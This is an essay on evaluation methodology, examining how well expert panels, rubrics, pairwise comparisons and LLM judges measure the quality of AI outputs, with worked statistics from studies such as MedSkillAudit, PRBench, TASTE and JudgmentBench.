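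An error of that size is nearly as wide as the limited-release grade, which covers scores from 75 to 84. Suppose a skill has a true score of 80, in the middle of that grade. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of two experts has only a 40% chance of falling between 75 and 85. It has a 30% chance of being high enough for full production and a 30% chance of being low enough for a beta version or rejection. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take seven or eight experts.

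The audit's ICC with the consensus was 0.449, while the ICC between the two experts was 0.300. These figures are not directly comparable, because the audit was compared with an average of two people's scores, in which some individual errors cancel out, while each expert was compared with one other person's scores, which kept all of that person's errors.

A third expert, as reliable as the first two, would also agree more with their average than with either of them alone. If one expert's reliability is r and the average's is R, the expected correlation between a new expert and the average is √(r × R), which here is √(0.30 × 0.46) = 0.37. The corresponding ICC is about 0.36, because the averages vary less than one person's scores. The table compares this hypothetical expert with the published results. The average gaps in the last two columns are estimates from the published figures.

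| | Expert 1 with Expert 2 | Third expert with consensus (expected) | Audit with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | 0.300 | 0.36 | 0.449 |
| Average gap in points | 13.8 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Same release grade | 37.3% | – | 29.3% |
| Within one grade | 74.7% | – | 82.7% |
| Weighted kappa for grades | 0.270 | – | 0.215 |

In a like-for-like comparison, the audit's lead in ICC shrinks from 0.15 to less than 0.09. The interval for the audit's ICC runs from 0.250 to 0.610, so the audit could be slightly worse than another expert or considerably better. The average gap in points is almost the same for the audit and the hypothetical expert.

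*MedSkillAudit* also supports its claim by comparing the standard deviations of the gaps, which were 9.5 points for the audit and 12.4 for the experts. The standard deviation measures how much the gaps vary rather than how large they are. A judge that scored every skill exactly 30 points above the consensus would have a standard deviation of zero.

The audit did worse on release grades, which decide what happens to a skill. It matched the consensus grade less often than the experts matched each other, even though the consensus should be easier to match than a single expert. However, it was within one grade more often. One reason for the larger misses is that the audit's veto rules can push a skill's score into the reject range, while the experts sometimes scored the same skill much higher.

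The audit's higher ICC shows that the agreement between the experts isn't a ceiling for an automated system, although the paper calls it a "realistic reference ceiling". With a reliability of 0.46, a perfect judge would correlate with the consensus at 0.68. The audit's correlation, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 0.46. The audit may therefore be about as good as one of these experts and still be far from perfect.

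The experts might have agreed more with a different procedure. They had no calibration session, and "Expert 1" was two people. One scored the first 45 skills and the other scored the last 30, which, judging by the published skill numbers, covered academic writing and a miscellaneous category. The experts gave different grades to 28 of those 30 skills, compared with 20 of the first 45. Expert 2 also switched to a different rating form after skill 45, so the change of rater, the change of form and the type of skill could each explain the difference.

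The paper's most striking result is an ICC of −0.567 between the audit and the expert consensus on academic writing. The paper attributes this to the audit penalising cautious wording and orderly paragraphs as signs of AI-written text, while the experts consider them good scientific style. This is plausible, but the experts disagreed on the grades for all 15 of these skills, so their average is a weak standard for judging whether the audit was wrong.

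### Comparing a judge with a left-out expert

A fair test compares the judge and each expert against the same scores. The organisers leave one expert out, average the others' scores, and check how well the left-out expert and the judge each match that average. They repeat this for every expert and average the results.

The four memos that Raters A, B and C scored can serve as an example. The lawyers' scores correlate with one another at 0.74 on average. Suppose an LLM judge gives the memos 8, 7, 5 and 5. Its scores correlate with the average of all three lawyers at 0.82, so it seems to do better than the lawyers. Leaving out one lawyer at a time gives a different result:

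| Lawyer left out | Lawyer with the other two | Judge with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Rater B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Rater C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The judge is now slightly behind. Four memos are far too few to separate 0.84 from 0.81, but the example shows that the unfair comparison can favour the judge even when the fair one doesn't. In a real study, researchers should also calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two averages, for example by bootstrapping the memos.

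With only two experts, leaving one out means comparing the judge with each expert alone. The average of the judge's two results can then be compared with the agreement between the experts. *MedSkillAudit* could have included this comparison using its existing scores.

The opposite mistake is to compare an expert with an average that includes the expert's own scores. Suppose three people give every memo a random score. Each person's scores will correlate at about 0.58 with the average of the three, because their own scores make up a third of it. An LLM judge's scores aren't part of the average, so this comparison makes the experts look too good relative to the judge.

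Something similar may affect the human benchmark in a large study of LLM judges. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 data sets of human judgements about language. Where several people had rated each item, the researchers calculated an "upper bound" from how well single raters agreed with the combined ratings, which apparently included the single rater's own. Most models scored well below this bound. On the quality of recipes, however, GPT-4o correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, while the bound was 0.65. This is possible because the bound reflects how closely one fallible person, rather than a perfect judge, matches the combined ratings.

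The same study found that every model's scores correlated better with ratings from non-experts than with ratings from experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, though they call this speculative. Another possible explanation is that the expert ratings in these data sets were less reliable, perhaps because fewer experts rated each item. That would lower the noise ceiling, and every model would correlate less well with the expert ratings even if it judged both kinds of material equally well.

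### Judges and experts on yes-or-no criteria

PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, comes close to a fair comparison. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLM judges mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. They compared each judge with each expert separately and averaged the two results, so they measured the judges against individual experts, just as they measured the experts against each other.

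The researchers reported Cohen's kappa and macro F1. F1 combines the share of criteria marked as met that are really met with the share of met criteria that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by marking nearly everything as met.

| | Cohen's kappa with an expert | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
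| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, which suggests that the judges and experts did about equally well. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it costs less to run.

A judge can match the experts' agreement with each other and still make as many mistakes as they do. Suppose each expert marks 90% of criteria correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will both be right or both be wrong 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A judge that is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with each expert 82% of the time, while a perfect judge will agree 90% of the time. By similar reasoning, if the PRBench experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their kappa of 0.589 with each other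 implies that a perfect judge's kappa with either of them would be about √0.589 = 0.77. The best judges reached 0.60, so they are roughly as good as one expert and well short of perfect.

PRBench also reports 93.9% agreement between experts, but that figure comes from having an independent expert mark whether each finished criterion was valid. It doesn't measure how accurately anyone applied the criteria to an answer.

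HealthBench's physician labels allow a similar test on a much larger scale. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments with all 60,896 labels using balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The score is an average over 34 criteria that physicians wrote for use across many conversations.

| | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 |
| Average physician | 0.65 |
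| GPT-4.1, as HealthBench's developers reported | 0.71 |

A judge that guessed at random but said "met" as often as the physicians did would score about 0.5, so the average physician's 0.65 is only moderately better than guessing. Low agreement among the physicians limits how high any judge or physician can score, so 0.71 may be closer to the best achievable result than it looks. It is also another case of a judge matching physicians' labels better than the typical physician does.

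DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a weakness that its overall score of 0.62 does not show. It beat the physicians in three of the seven themes, including global health (0.69 to 0.65), but scored 0.45 to their 0.57 on "complex responses", the theme that covers how detailed a response should be for the situation. For researchers who use the model to judge whether answers are too long or too complicated, the 0.45 is more relevant than the overall score.

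### Choosing between research proposals

Experts can also provide a gold standard by choosing the better of two pieces of work. In the TASTE benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

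At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred a proposal, researchers in the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that the researcher had called strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only these strongly confident preferences, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons. These limits left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

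The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The model and human figures measure agreement with the same labels, and the human estimate comes only from researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person who supplied the label. This is another form of the left-out comparison, and it makes the gap between the model and humans much easier to interpret than the one in MedSkillAudit.

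In many pairs, no single left-out researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement by drawing one left-out score at random for each proposal and treating the proposal with the higher score as preferred. They believe this slightly underestimates human agreement, because people use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one left-out researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

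Other choices favour the humans. The 77% covers 85 pairs and leaves out seven ties, whereas the models had to choose every time. Counting each tie as half right would lower the figure to about 75%. The researchers also chose the filters after seeing that they raised agreement in the same data, so a new group of researchers might agree less often.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the human estimate by nearly as much. The 17-point difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Baig and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about which model is better.

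Part of the gap comes from a systematic error. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If that result comes from the same test as the overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

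A perfect judge could match more than 77% of the labels, so that figure isn't a noise ceiling. If the labels and the left-out preferences are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each must be right about 87% of the time to agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels. The labels may be more accurate than that, since they come from confident researchers with clear preferences, which would raise the ceiling.

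These figures apply only to pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference. On ordinary pairs, researchers agreed barely more often than chance, so we could learn almost nothing about a model's judgement from its agreement with one researcher.

### When errors cancel in a ranking of models

Panel scores that are too noisy to grade a single artefact can still rank AI models well, because a model's score is usually an average over many artefacts. Suppose each panel score has a random error of 9.5 points, as in MedSkillAudit. Over 100 memos, the error in a model's average is 9.5/√100 = 0.95 points if the errors are independent, and the error in the gap between two models' averages is about 1.3 points. A constant error, such as raters scoring everything 5 points too low, doesn't change the gap because it shifts both averages equally.

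Collecting more answers doesn't shrink or cancel a bias that favours one model. Suppose Model A deserves an average of 70 and Model B deserves 72, but A writes longer memos and all the raters give long memos 5 extra points. A then wins by 75 to 72.

| Error in the scores | Size for one memo | Effect on the gap between two models over 100 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | 9.5 points | About 1.3 points |
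| Same for every memo | 5 points | None |
| Only on one model's memos | 5 points | 5 points |

A judge that shares the panel's bias can correlate better with the panel score than one that measures quality perfectly. In the earlier example of lawyers who overrate long memos, real quality had a variance of 100, the shared bias added 25, and each lawyer's own errors added 75. The average of three lawyers therefore has a variance of 100 + 25 + 75/3 = 150. A judge that measured real quality perfectly would correlate with this average at √(100/150) = 0.82. If it also overrated long memos exactly as the lawyers do, the correlation would rise to √(125/150) = 0.91. Correcting for attenuation with the panel's ICC would raise the biased judge's correlation to 1.00 and the unbiased judge's to only 0.89.

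Bavaresco and colleagues similarly warn that people and LLM judges may seem to agree only because they have similar biases. They also found that models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. A judge that has passed a test on human essays may therefore do worse on the AI-generated answers it is meant to rank.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's limited agreement with physicians doesn't affect its comparisons between training methods, because the same judge scores every method. This is true only if the judge's errors are similar for every method. Some evidence from medicine supports this, because the methods' ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.6-luna replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

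On science questions, however, the choice of judge reversed the result. The researchers had both judges compare, without a rubric, a small model's answers from before and after it was trained with rubric scores as the reward. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. At least one of the judges must have had a strong bias for or against the trained model's writing style. Adding more questions would have made each judge's result look more certain without correcting that bias.

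Researchers can check for this problem by calculating the average gap between the judge's scores and the panel's for each model. If the judge scores every model 4 points too high, the ranking stays the same, but the same error on only one model could put it in first place. PRBench's published kappa can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it pools GPT-5's answers with Claude's. This matters because OpenAI made both the judge, o4-mini, and the two models at the top of the benchmark. Comparing the gaps still can't reveal a bias that the judge shares with the experts, since both would overrate the same model by the same amount.

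## Whether rubric totals track quality

To find the errors that a judge shares with the panel, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from scoring with the same rubric.

### What raters can agree on

In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and language models grade legal answers, reports a reliability of 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Part of that 0.96 may come from a bias the professors shared, as with the lawyers who all overrated long memos. Nagl cites other studies in which graders gave higher marks to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

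A single rater can also be consistent without being right. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, created 880 automated raters from 11 language models by varying the instructions and the scoring method. Each assessed 189 people from interviews, usually by scoring eight depression symptoms. The symptom scores rose and fell together, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.91 out of 1. Lin then checked how well each rater separated people who had screened positive on a depression questionnaire from those who hadn't. Across raters, the correlation between this ability and internal consistency was only 0.02.

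Lin's explanation resembles the halo effect, since a model can score all eight symptoms from one overall impression, whether that impression is right or wrong. The stability of scores when Lin reworded the instructions was more informative. Raters with more stable scores tended to separate the two groups better, with a correlation of 0.71.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in the evidence that the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

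### Three ways to check a panel's scores

One way to check whether scores track quality is to compare them with a later outcome. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for research ideas that experts had already scored from 1 to 10. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 ideas from a language model and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

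| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, before the work | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall score, before the work | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall score, after the work | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, whose scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores after people carried the ideas out. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant. Individual ideas' scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Random error in the reviews and differences in how well people carried out the ideas may explain some of the weak correlation, but they probably don't explain why the AI ideas' average fell so much further.

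Another check is to make artefacts that differ in a known way and see whether the scores reflect the difference. For instance, a researcher could misstate the filing deadline in a memo by a month and see how many points the memo loses. The researcher knows which version is better, but the test only covers faults someone thought to introduce.

The third option is to judge the same artefacts by a different method. If the two methods disagree, random error may be the reason. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, the average rating of four experts for 24 counselling sessions correlated at only 0.57 with separate scores, each given by a single expert. Spearman's correction for random error in both sets raises this to about 0.86, which suggests that the two sets measured much the same thing. The same four experts supplied both,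 though, so habits they carried from one to the other may have raised the figure.

Two grading methods can agree closely because they share a bias. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI graders ranked people's work in almost the same order with a rubric as with pairwise comparisons (a rank correlation of 0.934). If those graders favoured long answers, they probably did so under both methods.

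### How pairwise choices become scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two artefacts and picks the better one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing on a scale. A lawyer may not know whether a memo's reasoning deserves a 6 or a 7 but still see that it is better than another memo's.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each artefact a strength, θ, and predicts how often one will beat another:

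P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

Suppose memos A, B and C have strengths of 0.69, 0 and −0.69, so their values of e^θ are 2, 1 and 0.5. A should beat B in 2/3 (67%) of comparisons, B should beat C in 1/1.5 (67%), and A should beat C in 2/2.5 (80%). In practice, software finds the strengths that make the raters' choices most likely. It can compare A with C even if no rater has compared them directly, as long as both have been compared with B.

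The predictions of a Bradley–Terry model depend only on the differences between the memos' strengths, so researchers usually set the average strength to zero. If every memo improved by the same amount next year, the scores would stay the same. The organisers therefore can't tell from a score whether a memo is good enough to send to a client, unless they include some memos whose quality they already know.

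### Lawyers' choices and lawyers' scores

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, compared pairwise choices with rubric scores on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief and writing a closing checklist for a share purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. The researchers created the differences in quality themselves rather than judge quality by court decisions, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

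For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each document set the same level for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take positions, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

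| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often the higher level won a single comparison | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per score or choice | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlations, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task. They ranked the three levels by average rubric score or by Bradley–Terry strength, compared each ranking with the intended order, and averaged the results over the 30 tasks.

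The gap in rank correlation is much larger than the gap in single comparisons because the correlation is based on pooled judgments. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels. If each one picks the higher level 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled choices put 91% of pairs in the intended order, while the pooled rubric scores put only 57% in that order. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the performance of a large panel, while a single lawyer's choice went against the intended order a third of the time.

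A rank correlation over three items is also coarse. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An average of 0.908 over 30 tasks is roughly what would result if 24 or 25 tasks were ordered perfectly and the rest each had one neighbouring pair reversed. Random orders would have an expected average of zero, but the average over 30 tasks would typically differ from zero by about 0.13, so the rubrics' 0.150 is hard to distinguish from chance.

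Whether pairwise choices save time depends on the number of documents. With three documents, three rubric scores take about 14 minutes and three choices take about 6. With ten documents, ten scores would take 47 minutes, while choosing between the documents in all 45 pairs would take 86. A panel can skip many of those pairs by using the Bradley–Terry model, but it loses some precision.

### Whether the intended order was right

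The result depends on whether the three quality levels reflect real differences in quality. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and considered the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 chose the excellent document over the good one in only 69% of comparisons, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67%. The researchers deliberately chose subtle differences because obvious ones would have made the lawyers' choices trivial. In some pairs, though, the document from the lower level may have been just as good. GPT-5.4's check was also a pairwise comparison, so it confirmed the kind of difference that pairwise comparison can detect.

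The most experienced lawyers barely distinguished between the levels. The seven with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the three with at most three years. These groups are very small, but one would expect senior lawyers to be at least as good at recognising better legal work.

Length is a bigger problem. In 99.3% of pairs, the higher-level document was also longer, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with a new lower-level document longer than the excellent one. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

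To estimate the effect of length, the researchers assumed that being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent document's share and being shorter subtracts L, while all its other advantages add Q:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. The remaining third is uncertain, with an interval from 6% to 57%. Length may not be a bias here, because the new documents may have gained useful analysis as they got longer. With the effect of length removed, the excellent document would win 57.0% of comparisons, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. That comparison is rough, since the repeated pairs all included an excellent document and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

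The rubrics may also have missed much of what differed between the levels. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 of the 84 criteria concerned one of the six qualities, usually completeness. Excellent and intermediate documents usually earned the same points on a criterion. The excellent ones earned more on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. On a rubric with 13 criteria, about the average in the study, an excellent document would earn more points on 1.8 criteria and fewer on 1.4. The same model wrote all the documents from the same sources, so they probably contained many of the same facts.

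Penalties made the problem worse when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Intermediate, good and excellent documents earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 in penalties, so the excellent documents had the lowest average total, at 7.3. Removing penalties raised the share of tasks on which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. It made little difference when the lawyers did the scoring themselves.

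Nagl objects that the experiment raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. The researchers partly tested this objection with documents that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still picked the intended winner more often by choosing between documents (58%) than by scoring them (45%). No lawyers took part in this test.

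*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that these particular rubrics can't rank similar documents from one model. It is weaker evidence that lawyers' choices track legal quality, because much of their success was associated with length. Comparison also did better in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024), where GPT-4's agreement with human essay scores had an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.674 with pairwise comparisons and 0.567 with a basic rubric.

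*JudgmentBench* doesn't recommend giving up rubrics. Unlike a choice between two memos, marks for each criterion show what is wrong with the rejected memo, and other people can check them. The paper suggests that rubrics may be more useful for diagnosis than for ranking, or as a guide for raters while they compare documents.

### Spreadsheets and law exams

Rubrics look far more successful in *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can build financial models. These are large spreadsheets that, for example, value a company or plan a buyout, and they took human experts an average of 18 hours to build. Graders used rubrics with up to 140 criteria, and their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and at 0.965 with a lead expert's. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judge, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.204 without the rubric and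 0.627 with it.

Agreement between the graders may be inflated, because a finance analyst guided them and verified their scorecards afterwards. The judge's improvement is also hard to attribute to the rubric's content alone. The judge worked through the spreadsheet category by category when it had the rubric, but otherwise gave one overall score, following a rough guide written by someone with no financial expertise. If the correlations cover the 20 AI-built spreadsheets that people graded, their 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.26 to 0.59 without the rubric and 0.26 to 0.84 with it.

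More importantly, the human experts had used the same rubric, so a judge that follows it will come closer to their scores whether or not the rubric measures quality. The figures of 0.986 and 0.627 measure how similarly different graders apply a rubric, while the 0.150 in *JudgmentBench* measures how well rubric totals reproduce a ranking made by other means. Because these are different properties, one rubric could produce all three figures.

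Krumdick and colleagues report something closer to a test of validity. Graders judged that one of the ten spreadsheets by human experts, two of GPT-5.4's ten and six of Claude Opus 4.6's ten would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. The average rubric scores put the three in the same order, at 77.2, 70.9 and 61.8. The match is partly built in, because the rubrics deduct more points for mistakes that take more work to fix, though this is a sensible way to tie points to something a client cares about.

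In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade law exams with a detailed rubric. Its grades correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93, so the contrast isn't simply between finance and law. Nagl reports correlations across the four exams of 0.78 to 0.93 with the rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 without it, and no further gain from adding pairwise comparison. The professor's grades may reflect the rubric, so this evidence has the same weakness as the finance result.

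*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) largely avoids that weakness because it used people's choices between two sets of search results as the reference. On 2,000 pairs, a language model's choice matched the human one 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Equal weights did almost as well, at 79.0%, but dropping the negative criteria lowered agreement to 72.8%.

These differences probably arise because the artefacts varied in different ways from study to study. Exam answers differ in how many of the question's issues the student finds, and spreadsheets differ in whether they have broken formulas or missing sections. A rubric can list these things in advance for raters to check. The people who compared search results were told to consider particular qualities, such as usefulness and freshness, which a rubric can also cover. The legal documents in *JudgmentBench* differed mainly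 in depth and length, so they scored the same on most criteria.

Other studies also find that raters agree more closely on questions with a definite answer. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters, including language models, had an alpha of 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper had used, but 0.536 on whether the paper had used it properly. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two LLM judges had an ICC of 0.812 on whether an answer combined at least two papers, but almost no agreement on the broadest criterion.

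Scoring against a list of checkable points can miss the one that matters most. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge, given an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

The explanation also implies that a rubric can stop distinguishing between AI models as they improve. It may separate them well while some miss basic points, then produce mostly tied scores once they all meet the criteria and differ only in judgement.

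### Alternatives to a single score

Organisers who doubt the total can publish a score for each dimension. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that do financial research. Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 have almost the same overall score, 71.6 and 71.2, but Muse Spark leads by 3.4 points on factual criteria, and Fable leads by less than a point on each of the other three dimensions. Someone who needs reliable facts learns more from the separate scores than from the total.

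A profile of dimension scores ranks two models only if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. GPT-6 Astra led on all four dimensions, so it ranks first under any weights, but the order of the next two models depends on the weights. If two models were equally good and their results on the four dimensions were independent, one or the other would lead on all four only one time in eight. Each dimension score also rests on fewer criteria than the total, so it is usually less reliable.

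An interval keeps the single score but shows its uncertainty. In the earlier example with 100 memos per model, the gap between two averages had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a lead of less than about 2.6 points is uncertain. Suppose three models score 70, 72 and 74. The third is clearly better than the first, but the second can't be separated from either. A leaderboard would have to show ties, and breaking them would take many more memos. The interval also doesn't cover biases that all the raters share.

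Publishing every rater's score preserves disagreements that an average hides. One person in Lin's study reported only mild symptoms, yet half of the 880 automated raters flagged them for depression. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that when raters with different backgrounds agree on a difficult judgement, the case is probably unusually clear, and so useful for training other raters.

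A benchmark still has to turn the spread into a ranking, and keeping only the cases with broad agreement can distort that ranking. After adjusting the raters' thresholds, Lin kept only the cases on which at least 80% of them agreed. This raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 78% to 86%, but it removed 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive and only 22 of the 104 who hadn't. A benchmark that dropped disputed memos in the same way would probably lose many of the hard ones, which are the most useful for comparing strong models.

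When experts disagree on principle, as the three psychiatrists seemed to, the organisers can report a separate score for each school of thought. A single total tends to favour the majority. Nagl describes a Thai bar exam study in which three examiners disagreed about how to grade an answer because the rules did not cover the point. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

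Separate scores need enough raters in each school. If one rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of twelve raters has a reliability of 0.84, but splitting the panel into three schools of four lowers the reliability to 0.63 for each school. The loss will be smaller if members of a school agree more closely with one another than with the other raters, which they should if the schools are real. If the schools rank the models differently, the organisers must publish several rankings or choose another set of weights, one for each school.
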